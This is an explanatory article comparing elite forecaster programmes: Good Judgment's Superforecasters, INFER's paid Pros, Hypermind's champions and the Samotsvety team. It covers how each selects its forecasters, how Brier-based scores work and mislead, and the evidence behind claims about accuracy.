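# Elite forecaster labels outside Good Judgment: INFER, Hypermind, Samotsvety and Metaculus

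## How Good Judgment selects its Superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person whose probability estimates of future events are much more accurate than other people's. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania first used the word for their best volunteers in the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the team they led in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. It is now a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project. The capitalized word refers to someone whom the project or the company has certified, while people use the lowercase word for anyone who forecasts very well. Other forecasting communities, including INFER, Hypermind, Samotsvety and Metaculus, have their own elite forecasters.

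All of them work on questions that will have a definite answer by a fixed date. An early example from the tournament was whether Robert Mugabe would leave the presidency of Zimbabwe by the end of September 2011. A forecaster gives a probability, revises it as news comes in, and gets a score once the outcome is clear. These scores make up the forecaster's track record.

### The tournament of 2011–2015

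The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events of interest to intelligence analysts, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and the spillover from Syria's civil war. Each group could use any methods it liked and the most accurate group won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later account written partly by members of the Good Judgment Project (GJP). Groups that missed IARPA's accuracy targets had to leave. After two years only the GJP remained, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc, put the GJP's lead over the other four teams at 35% to 72%.

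According to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016), the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. The GJP's volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychometric and political knowledge tests, followby an hour of training. They received a gift certificate of $150 or $250 a season if they made 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy.

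The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. Some worked alone or in teams in prediction polls, where people state probabilities and a formula combines them. Others traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability.

### Brier scores and relative Brier scores

IARPA judged accuracy by the Brier score. For each possible answer, the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not) is squared, and the squares are added up. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), so lower is better. Someone who says 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5 whatever happens.

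Suppose a forecaster gave an event an 80% chance, the crowd gave it 60%, and it happened. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and the crowd's is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32. The relative Brier score is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's, or −0.24. A negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Subtracting the crowd's score helps adjust for how difficult the questions are. A person who answers only easy questions will get low Brier scores without any special skill, but the crowd will do well on those questions too.

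A forecast made the day before an election is easier than one made months earlier, so the GJP scored every forecaster on every day that a question was open and averaged the daily scores. It carried each person's last forecast forward until they changed it. If a volunteer skipped a question, the GJP gave them the average score of the others in their experimental group.

### The top 2%

After each season, the GJP ranked its volunteers within their experimental groups, by Brier score in the polls and by play-money earnings in the markets, and invited the top 2% of each group to be Superforecasters the next season (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). The first intake was 60 people, whom the project divided at random into five teams of 12, according to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*. Teammates shared information and debated the questions, but each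 gave a separate forecast. By the fourth season there were 261 active Superforecasters.

Among thousands of forecasters, a few will finish near the top by chance, and a group picked for one lucky year should fall back toward the average in the next. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), Mellers et al. reported that the Superforecasters did not fall back, two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which draws on Tetlock's book, gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters, and says that about 70% of Superforecasters kept their status from year to year. The 70% presumably refers to people whose scores stayed in the top band, because under the rule that Atanasov and colleagues describe, Superforecasters lost the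 title only if they dropped out or asked to rejoin the regular forecasters, not for a bad season.

Atanasov and colleagues found that rankings persisted much less among volunteers who never reached the top 2%. These volunteers' rankings in consecutive seasons correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 in the polls, and at only 0.25 and 0.18 in the markets, where one big bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's results for the year. Leaving out the best performers narrows the range of skill and lowers such correlations, so these figures don't contradict the 0.65, but they are still a reason to be careful with anyone's rank from a single season.

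The persistence of superforecasters' skill doesn't mean they had it from the start. They worked with one another, and the project paid for their travel to workshops. Mellers et al. called them "partly discovered and partly created", and credited motivation and a richer working environment along with cognitive ability. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), the best forecasters were notable for inductive reasoning, open-mindedness and knowledge of geopolitics, and they treated forecasting as something to practise. Warren Hatch, who later helped run the company, became a superforecaster partly by imitation. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* describes how he copied the best forecasters' habits, writing out his reasons and revising more often, until "it clicked" after a couple of months.

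AI Impacts reports that Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. It also reports that the GJP's official forecasts beat a control group, a simple average of ordinary forecasters, by more than 60%. That margin reflects the whole system, including its weighting formulas, and not the Superforecasters alone.

### Elite crowds against larger ones

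Clients who buy forecasts usually want one number from a group. Atanasov and colleagues used the 136 questions of the fourth season to test whether a small group of proven forecasters produces a better number than a big unselected one, which is a separate question from individual skill. They compared four groups, two in team polls and two in markets with an automated trading partner that always quotes a price.

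| Group | Forecasters | Brier score of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, team polls | 139 | 0.156 |
| Superforecasters, market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary forecasters, team polls | 430 | 0.203 |
| Ordinary forecasters, market | 404 | 0.215 |

The elite crowds were about 21% more accurate overall, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times their size. The choice between polls and markets made no statistically significant difference. A plain average of the forecasts from just two elite teams, 24 to 28 people, was more accurate than the forecasts of 430 ordinary forecasters combined with the best available formula. The elite crowds' advantage came entirely from discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. They were no better at calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance, for example,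 happen about 70% of the time.

Volunteers who had earned the Superforecaster title through market profits later did as well in the elite polls as those who had earned it through Brier scores. The researchers had expected the traders to do worse.

The researchers did not assign Superforecasters to polls or markets at random, and many chose for themselves, which weakens the finding that the two systems tied. The Superforecasters had also worked together for up to three seasons, so the comparison cannot separate how much of their lead came from selection and how much from the treatment they received. The 2% cutoff suited the tournament's circumstances, and nobody could test a 5% cutoff afterward. Two of the four authors, Mellers and Tetlock, co-founded the company that sells Superforecasters' work.

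### The claim about intelligence analysts

No one can point to data behind the best-known claim about Superforecasters, that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post on November 1, 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for such analysts. Later writers, including the GJP's leaders, linked the figure to a study by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

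Goldstein's team compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded, with the GJP's best-performing formula. The formula combined recent poll forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and Superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records and high test scores, and then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. Over 139 questions in 2013–14, the formula's average Brier score was about 0.15 and the market's was about 0.23, an advantage of 34.7% for the formula.

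*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a March 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, set out the problem. Misha Yagudin belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting team independent of Good Judgment. The GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market in the same period, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So at least part of the 34.7% probably came from the formula, and an equally clever formula applied to the analysts' forecasts might have closed much of the gap. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, though several other formulas came within 2% of it.

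The first version of Arb's post also credited the 34.7% to superforecasters. Arb changed the wording after a commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment then confirmed that the study contained no group made up only of Superforecasters. Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, doubted that much can be learned about experts from the comparison, since an analyst who specialised in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble.

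In their reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler conceded that Good Judgment had no data comparing individual Superforecasters with individual analysts, and that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They argued indirectly instead, noting that in its fourth year the GJP had a market for Superforecasters only, whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the formula that had beaten the analysts' market the year before. This is suggestive, but it combines two comparisons from different years and different questions. They could not say where Ignatius got the 30%, and fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

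Two years after the company withdrew the older version, Atanasov and colleagues still cited Goldstein for the statement that elite teams were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

### Entry since the project ended

Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague turned Good Judgment into a company in 2014, a year before the government tournament finished, according to Entrepreneur. The company now recruits Superforecasters each autumn from Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), its public forecasting site, where people choose which questions to answer and when. The tournament had ranked thousands of volunteers on a common set of questions.

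Good Judgment lists its conditions on the page "How to become a Superforecaster", and a commenter reproduced them under Bayesian's *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. A candidate must have forecast on at least 100 GJ Open questions, over any number of years. The company considers many measures but looks most closely at the average accuracy score per closed question. On GJ Open, this is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, as *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* explains. Good Judgment also reads the candidate's comments, because clients want to see the reasoning behind a number, and looks for collegiality, because Superforecasters work in teams. People who consistently outperform the crowd become eligible for the annual selection and possibly a trial engagement. Those who then complete a three-month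 probation get the title.

The GJP ranked forecasters and applied a cutoff, so any outsider with the data could have checked the selection. The present rules have no accuracy cutoff, and the company judges comment quality and collegiality itself. The commenter who reproduced the rules on Manifold objected that they leave a lot of room for subjective judgement. The extra criteria make sense for a firm that sells written forecasts by teams, but they also mean that someone can fail to become a Superforecaster for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

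### How many questions it takes

The minimum of 100 questions helps separate skill from luck, as the earlier example illustrates. If the forecaster's 80% was exactly right and the crowd's 60% was too low, the event happens four times in five, and the forecaster gains 0.24 on the crowd each time. One time in five it does not happen, and the forecaster loses 0.56. The average gain is only 0.08 a question, and single results vary widely around it. If every question were like this one and all were independent, it would take about 64 of them for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With the crowd at 70% instead of 60%, it would take about 256.

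Results from real tournaments are more encouraging, because track records help predict future accuracy well before they prove anything about one person. In 2018 and 2019 IARPA ran a follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Researchers from SAGE, one of its three competing groups, tested how soon past results became informative by following volunteers over 188 questions in the first season. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance (accuracy and activity together) predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. The number of forecasts a person had made was the most useful part of the record until about 40 questions had resolved, after which accuracy was more useful. With 80 resolved, models that combined the record with test scores and demographics explained between 34% and 57% of the differences between forecasters on the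 remaining questions. The better models adjusted for how hard each question was and how early people had answered.

Those counts cover all the questions resolved in the competition. The average volunteer had answered about 14 of the 188, so a personal record of 100 questions is much more evidence than most of SAGE's forecasters supplied. But separating better forecasters from worse ones in a crowd is easier than certifying one person as exceptional, and even the best model left more than 40% of the differences unexplained.

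A self-described Superforecaster raised the same difficulty in an undated comment on Good Judgment Open, complaining that the site's leaderboards gave too much weight to luck and often ranked newcomers ahead of seasoned Superforecasters. The commenter and a colleague had searched about 18,000 players and found 21 newcomers with at least 20 scored questions, a Brier score less than 0.8 times the median, and good accuracy scores in every challenge they had entered.

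## Paid forecaster panels at INFER and Hypermind

INFER, a public forecasting site that served US policymakers, and Hypermind, a forecasting company based in New York and Paris, built panels of people chosen mainly for their past results. INFER paid its Pro Forecasters ("Pros") a monthly fee for their time. Hypermind's "champion forecasters" win prizes based on their performance.

### From Foretell to RAND

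INFER began in 2020 as Foretell, a pilot project on technology and security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), the aim was to work out what "the technology-security landscape" would look like in 2025. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built the platform and ran it under all its later names.

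In January 2022 Foretell moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and became INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. More than 2,000 people had forecast on the site by then. Russell (2022), the laboratory's chief scientist, told them in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that government policymakers would now define the questions and that Open Philanthropy was funding the programme. RAND, the policy research organisation, took over in February 2024 and relaunched the site that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI).

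### How INFER chose its Pros

Foretell named its first 50 Pros in April 2021, after a single season. Most had taken part extensively and scored highly on at least 10 resolved questions (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*), though 10 questions are far too few to rule out luck. A few places went to people who could show a high ranking on another site, such as Metaculus or GJ Open. Anyone hoping to join later had to forecast regularly and beat the median forecaster on most of their scored questions.

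For 2022 INFER planned to double the group to 100. It offered $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of forecasting, or $20 to $25 an hour, and reserved 10 to 15 places for people who had proved themselves elsewhere, according to INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022). Everyone else could try to earn a "Pro-Starter Award", which INFER gave twice a year for above-average accuracy and engagement. Winners had a good chance of being invited to join the group.

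INFER's 2023 Pro Forecaster group had 85 members. *2023 Pro Forecaster selections begin in December* (2022) gave the selection criteria as research on the questions, regular updating, thoughtful commentary and performance against the crowd. INFER also gave the 10 Pros with the best accuracy and engagement in 2022 a new title, Pro All Star, with a badge and slightly higher pay. Several of the 85 were active Good Judgment Superforecasters, according to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023), and a few had started forecasting only the season before.

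RAND cut the group to 50 in 2024 and gave its members assigned topics each month. It also hired six of them as adjuncts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Meet the RFI Adjuncts* (2025) says they would coach RAND's own researchers while continuing as Pros. Pros still earned $200 a month in 2025. Most still came from the site itself, but RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* invited applications from anyone who had ranked in the top 50 on a popular forecasting site. It also invited scientists, graduate students and other specialists in its priority topics, who needed no forecasting experience, so the title was no evidence of past accuracy for those who joined that way.

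INFER valued written reasoning because it used the Pros' comments in its reports to government to explain why the crowd disagreed with officials' own forecasts or was divided. Under the 2025 terms, INFER asked Pros to update their forecasts at least every two weeks and to look out for questions that had few forecasts or were about to close. Pros who met these commitments kept their status for the season, even if they forecast badly.

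INFER was much less selective in choosing its Pros than the Good Judgment Project, which took the top 2% of its forecasters. The table compares the number of Pros with the number of people ranked in the previous season. The RAND Forecasting Initiative displayed these rankings on forecasters' profiles.

| Season | Pros | Forecasters ranked the season before | Pros as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 152 | 33% |
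| 2022 | 100 (planned) | 397 | 25% |
| 2023 | 85 | 450 | 19% |
| 2024 | 50 | 375 | 13% |

These shares are rough. Some Pros came from other sites, and the rankings covered far fewer people than had ever made a forecast, presumably because they left out people who had made only a few.

### Measuring Pros against a crowd of Pros

In the 2022 season, the Pros made 21,225 forecasts and wrote 24,322 comments, which was most of the activity on the site. Their relative Brier score as a team was −1.04, the second best. Three of the ten most accurate individuals were Pros, including the top-ranked forecaster, who used the name Cassandra. INFER concluded that the Pros were "consistently more accurate than the crowd".

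That crowd included the Pros themselves, so the margin is hard to interpret. Foretell had defined a negative relative score as beating the median forecaster. Suppose that on some question every Pro has a Brier score of 0.20 and everyone else has 0.30. If Pros are 40% of the people answering, the median is 0.30 and each Pro gets a relative score of −0.10. If Pros are 60%, the median is 0.20 and each Pro gets zero, although their forecasts are just as accurate. Having many Pros in the crowd therefore tends to hide their advantage, and −1.04 may understate their lead over the unpaid forecasters. INFER's published results don't include a comparison with non-Pros alone, which would have settled this.

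Other features of the score make the result look less impressive. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, describes the Pro team's score as cumulative, meaning each resolved question adds to it or subtracts from it. If INFER calculated the 2022 score in the same way, −1.04 is a total for the whole season. Over 50 questions, for example, that would be a lead of about 0.02 per question. The median forecaster is also much easier to beat than the crowd's combined forecast, which is what INFER's clients received.

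INFER's claim that the Pros improved with practice is also based on a running total. A team that beats the crowd by the same small amount on every question will steadily improve its total without getting any better at forecasting. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reported that the Pro team improved its relative Brier score by 0.447 over the 2023 season and took this as a gain in accuracy.

The individual rankings are weak evidence too. Three of the ten most accurate forecasters in 2022 were Pros, and the other seven received no monthly fee. If 100 of the 450 people ranked that year were Pros, chance alone would put about two of them in the top ten, and three or more about 40% of the time. The Pros may still have been better on average, since the top ten is a poor measure of a whole group, and the programme also reported that they beat the crowd in 2021 and 2024. But they were paid to revisit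 their forecasts every week or two, and a score that counts every day a question is open favours people who keep up with the news. Nobody tested how the unpaid forecasters would have done with the same incentive.

### The closure of the site

In May 2025 RAND (2025) still hoped that the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) would become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions". The site closed in 2026, after seven seasons, and RFI gave no reason in the notice it left there. Cultivate Labs' founder has said that none of the more than 150 organisations that had used the company's services or those of its predecessor ever cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. According to the founder, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because senior people did not use the forecasts. The founder has an obvious interest in saying so,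 and was not talking about RAND in particular.

The programme, in which 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts, now exists only as a read-only archive. The archive includes leaderboards for each season and for all seasons combined, listed by chosen username, and 298 scored questions with their outcomes and crowd forecast histories. Former Pros and members of Samotsvety, a team known for its tournament results, can therefore still point to their rankings. RAND does not list the 183,752 written rationales, which had counted towards becoming a Pro, among the preserved material.

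### Hypermind's champion forecasters

Hypermind is much older than INFER. It started in 2000 as NewsFutures, a play-money prediction market that ran for a time on USA Today's website, and was renamed Lumenogic in 2010. In 2012 Tetlock asked the company to help the Good Judgment Project with its prediction markets. Hypermind says the project proved the existence of "a general-purpose forecasting elite", and calls this finding the basis of its own panel. The company launched the Hypermind market in 2014 to find and develop such people. According to the company's history, businesses were already paying for the predictions of NewsFutures' "champion forecasters" in the early 2000s.

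Hypermind advertises "hundreds of vetted champion forecasters" but publishes no threshold for becoming one, such as a minimum number of markets or a level of profit. Much of the selection happens through trading. Every trader starts with the same amount of play money and nobody gets a refill, so bad traders run out. Successful traders can place larger bets, which gives them more influence on the price. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their profits.

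Hypermind's prizes for these markets came to €72,000 over 12 years, while paying 85 INFER Pros $200 a month would have cost about $204,000 a year. INFER Pros could earn their fee by forecasting regularly, whereas Hypermind traders who are active but wrong earn nothing. But play-money profits are a noisy measure of skill, as the Good Judgment Project's markets showed. Surviving for many years on Hypermind is much stronger evidence of skill than having one good season, but without a published rule for naming champions, clients can't tell which of these a champion has done.

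The best evidence about the champions as individuals comes from a contest on infectious diseases that Hypermind ran with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which had 562 volunteers and 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. One topic was how many US states would have high levels of flu. The volunteers included 132 skilled traders whom Hypermind had "recruited and vetted" over several years in its market. Only 11 of the 132 had any professional background in health.

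Five of the top ten forecasters came from the Hypermind group. The group made up 23% of the participants, so by chance alone it would have had two or three forecasters in the top ten, and five or more only about 6% of the time. This suggests that skill at forecasting politics and business carries over to an unfamiliar subject, although ten people is a small sample and two of the paper's authors worked for Hypermind. Knowing the subject also helped, as seven of the top ten had a background in health. The winner was one of the very few who were both a public health professional and a Hypermind champion.

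The same contest shows that beating the median forecaster means little. On the 54 questions that the Hypermind traders could answer from the start, the median participant had a Brier score of 0.465, the same as giving every answer an equal probability. A simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, which only six individuals beat. Hypermind's full formula, which works much like the Good Judgment Project's, scored 0.245, and no individual beat it.

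Other organisations have treated the champions as equivalent to Good Judgment's forecasters. When the OECD (2024) hired Hypermind to estimate the risks and benefits of AI, it called the company's crowd "superforecasters" and said they had a solid track record but were not necessarily experts on AI.

### Hypermind's accuracy study

*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), published by Hypermind in July 2026, analyzes the market's whole history, covering 1,141 resolved markets and 981,180 trades since May 2014. About 70% of the markets were on elections and geopolitics. The average Brier score was 0.322, compared with 0.580 for giving every outcome an equal chance, an improvement of about 45%. On markets with two outcomes, the average was 0.249, compared with 0.500 for equal chances.

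A market can score well on yes-or-no questions just by leaning towards "no", because most dramatic events don't happen. Servan-Schreiber checked for this and found that 62% of Hypermind's yes-or-no markets ended in "no". A forecaster who was certain of "no" every time would have scored 0.767, much worse than chance. No sensible forecaster would be that certain, so a harder test is to compare Hypermind with someone who always put "no" at 62%, which would have scored about 0.47. Hypermind scored 0.222 on these markets, better than either.

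The comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets, is looser. The three platforms share hardly any questions, so Servan-Schreiber took scores for 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets on topics of general interest from an independent project, Brier.fyi. These scores use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, measured at the midpoint of each market's life. Hypermind scored 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after both were adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics. Because the questions, years and time horizons all differed, Servan-Schreiber concluded only that Hypermind was probably "in the same ballpark".

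Servan-Schreiber helped found Hypermind, so the study is a company's assessment of its own product. The company released the data, so outsiders can check the scores, but the trading file lists only the time, market, outcome, price and quantity of each trade, not who made it. The study is good evidence that Hypermind's prices are useful as probabilities, but it can't show how accurate a particular champion is or whether the vetted traders outperformed the rest.

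### The AI benchmark contest

Hypermind's best-known failure came in a contest about AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used the company to recruit forecasters. They predicted the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consisted of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consisted of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested image and video recognition.

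| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters had been much too confident as well as too low. They also somewhat underestimated progress on video and overestimated it on the image test, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading pictures.

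Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses. The record MATH result came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter, which may be why the MMLU result fell outside it. A wider range would probably not have helped much on MATH, because the result was so extreme. Others also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought Hypermind's forecasts were too high, and suspected that most machine learning researchers would have guessed even lower.

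The forecasters did a little better the next year. In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, within their range, but the best MMLU score was 86.4%, again far outside their range. Steinhardt compared five sets of forecasts on the two benchmarks and ranked Hypermind's last, behind Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd and of the AI experts and superforecasters in a separate tournament. The ranking was partly provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt later said that the Hypermind forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions, or else just weren't trying hard enough".

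Steinhardt called the forecasters "Hypermind superforecasters", but anyone could sign up for the contest, and 146 people appeared in the 2022 rankings. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the crowd Hypermind assembled for these questions than against its vetted champions, whose forecasts nobody scored separately.

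## Samotsvety, a team known by its tournament results

Samotsvety is a small forecasting team known for winning the first two seasons of Foretell, the site later renamed INFER, and for its members' results elsewhere. It doesn't run a forecasting site or award a title.

### How the team formed

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety by forecasting together on Foretell. They later invited people with very strong forecasting records and sensible comments, mostly from GJ Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Others joined through social connections. Lifland has acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The team publishes no entry rule, such as a minimum number of questions or an accuracy threshold.

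Some members worked with the team before they joined. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in the next month. Samotsvety (2022) listed five of them as members, the three founders plus Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro. Two of the other three, Gregory Lewis and @belikewater, are now members. The group put the risk at about 24 in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that equals an expected loss of about 10 hours of life. The group did not advise people to leave major cities.

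The estimate drew the team's best-known praise, from Alexander (2022) in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander called the members some of the world's best superforecasters and wrote that if tournaments exist to show whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". Samotsvety quotes the passage on its home page. Alexander was using "superforecaster" in the loose sense. Of the five members named in March 2022, only Cambeiro appears with Good Judgment's title in the team's September 2022 list.

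### The INFER scores

Alexander also wrote that the team won by an "absolutely obscene margin", quoting a description of the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team" by relative Brier score. Samotsvety has published its scores for both seasons, but an older version of its page gives different figures for 2021.

| Season | Samotsvety | Runner-up | INFER's Pros | Samotsvety's score as a multiple of the runner-up's |
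|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | None yet | 14.7 |
| 2021, as of September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| 2021, later figures | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 3.7 |

The 2021 scores presumably changed because some questions resolved long after the season ended. "Twice as good" roughly fits the September 2022 figures, but Alexander wrote it six months earlier and linked to a newsletter from March 2021, so he was probably describing an earlier leaderboard. By the latest figures, the phrase understates the team's lead in both seasons.

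The ratio is a poor measure anyway. A runner-up who barely beats the median has a score close to zero, which can make the winner look many times better. Doubling the relative score also doesn't mean halving the error. Suppose the median forecaster has a Brier score of 0.30 on a question, the runner-up 0.28 and the winner 0.26. The winner's relative score is twice the runner-up's, but its error is only 7% smaller.

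Season scores are cumulative, as INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) confirms, so they also favor people who forecast more. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula that Cultivate Labs used at the time. It adds up a person's daily relative Brier scores on a question and divides the total by the number of days the question was open, including days when the person had no forecast in place. The score for one question must lie between −2 and 2, so −3.259 can't be an average per question.

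A team could therefore reach about −3.2 by beating the median by 0.16 on 20 questions or by 0.04 on 80. Starting early also helps, since someone who joins halfway through a question and beats the median by 0.10 a day improves their score by only 0.05. Samotsvety's page doesn't give the number of questions behind its scores, so readers can't tell from the scores how much more accurate the team was on a typical question.

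Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that even people who know nothing about a question can gain from answering it. Suppose one forecaster says 20%, another says 80%, and a third copies their average, 50%. However the question resolves, the first two average a Brier score of 0.68 and the copier gets 0.50, which is 0.18 better. The proof assumes that the site subtracts the average of other people's scores. Cultivate's formula subtracts the median score instead, so a gain isn't guaranteed, but a crowd's average forecast usually scores better than its median member.

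Forecasting volume alone probably does not explain Samotsvety's lead. INFER paid its Pros to forecast regularly, and they still finished far behind in 2021. Samotsvety reports that it also held first place in 2022 after cutting back its participation.

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that the scoring rule on Foretell and GJ Open was not "proper", meaning that forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by entering a probability they didn't believe. One of their examples was a comment by Yagudin, Sempere's teammate, on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook on antitrust grounds by January 2025. Yagudin wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" could come only years later, when Foretell scores would no longer matter. Sempere and Lawsen concluded that Yagudin had stopped reporting true probabilities on that question. The comment shows that a top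 forecaster on the site was thinking about points as well as accuracy, though it doesn't show that the team won this way.

### Members' records on GJ Open

Twelve of the 16 members on Samotsvety's list give their GJ Open Brier score alongside the median score for the same questions and dates. Yagudin's is 0.185 against a median of 0.275, a ratio of 0.67. The twelve ratios run from 0.63 (Mann) to 0.82 (@belikewater), so all twelve members had a lower average error than the typical forecaster on the questions they answered.

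Lewis, a Samotsvety member and Superforecaster, wrote *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* about the limits of such numbers. Lewis thinks comparing a forecaster with the median shows fairly reliably whether they are better than typical, but not how much better, because forecasters choose their questions. Political questions on GJ Open tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical questions do, which makes the median easier to beat. A forecaster also gains little by correcting a crowd that is nearly right. If an event has an 8% chance and the median forecast is 2%, a forecaster who says 8% will lose to the median 92% of the time and gain only about 0.007 per question on average.

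The raw Brier score is even more sensitive to the choice of questions. A theorem in Sempere and Lawsen's paper implies that someone with Yagudin's average of 0.185 should expect to worsen it by answering any yes-or-no question with a true probability between about 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Dividing by the median removes much of this problem, but it can't adjust for how good the other forecasters were.

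Luck has a larger effect on rankings based on few questions. Lewis's rank in GJ Open's question sets ranged from the top 0.1% to well below average. The best result came from a set of a dozen questions, where Lewis's forecast was closer to the outcome than the crowd's every time, often at about 20% when the crowd was at 40%.

Eight of the 16 members hold Good Judgment's title. Three of them, Mann, Jared Leibowich and @belikewater, did not have it in the September 2022 list, so they appear to have gained it after the team's wins. None of the founders has it. The average GJ Open ratio is about 0.73 both for the eight members with the title and for the four without it who give a ratio. Within these groups, the title is almost unrelated to accuracy on GJ Open, though the groups are small and Samotsvety had already selected their members for skill.

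### Is the team better than Superforecasters?

In September 2022, Lifland published the team's forecasts about AI and argued that they deserved more weight than a combined forecast from superforecasters. Lifland admitted to being biased but was "pretty confident" that Samotsvety was better, and gave three pieces of evidence.

Lifland thought the team's INFER results were its strongest. The three founders held three of the top four places on the leaderboard and had done much better than at least a few superforecasters, none of whom ranked above them. But the comparison covers only a handful of superforecasters, who may have spent far less time on the site, and the score rewards time spent there.

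The second was the Russian invasion of Ukraine. A few weeks beforehand, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that Russia would not invade, and Lifland gave 55%. Both thought an invasion less likely than not, but Lifland was closer, with a Brier score of about 0.61 against 1.41. Lifland gave the invasion 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence from a single event.

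The third was the Delta variant of the coronavirus. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a seven-day measure of US cases would rise above 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. The measure peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, since cases never reached the higher threshold, but still thought 2% was far too low.

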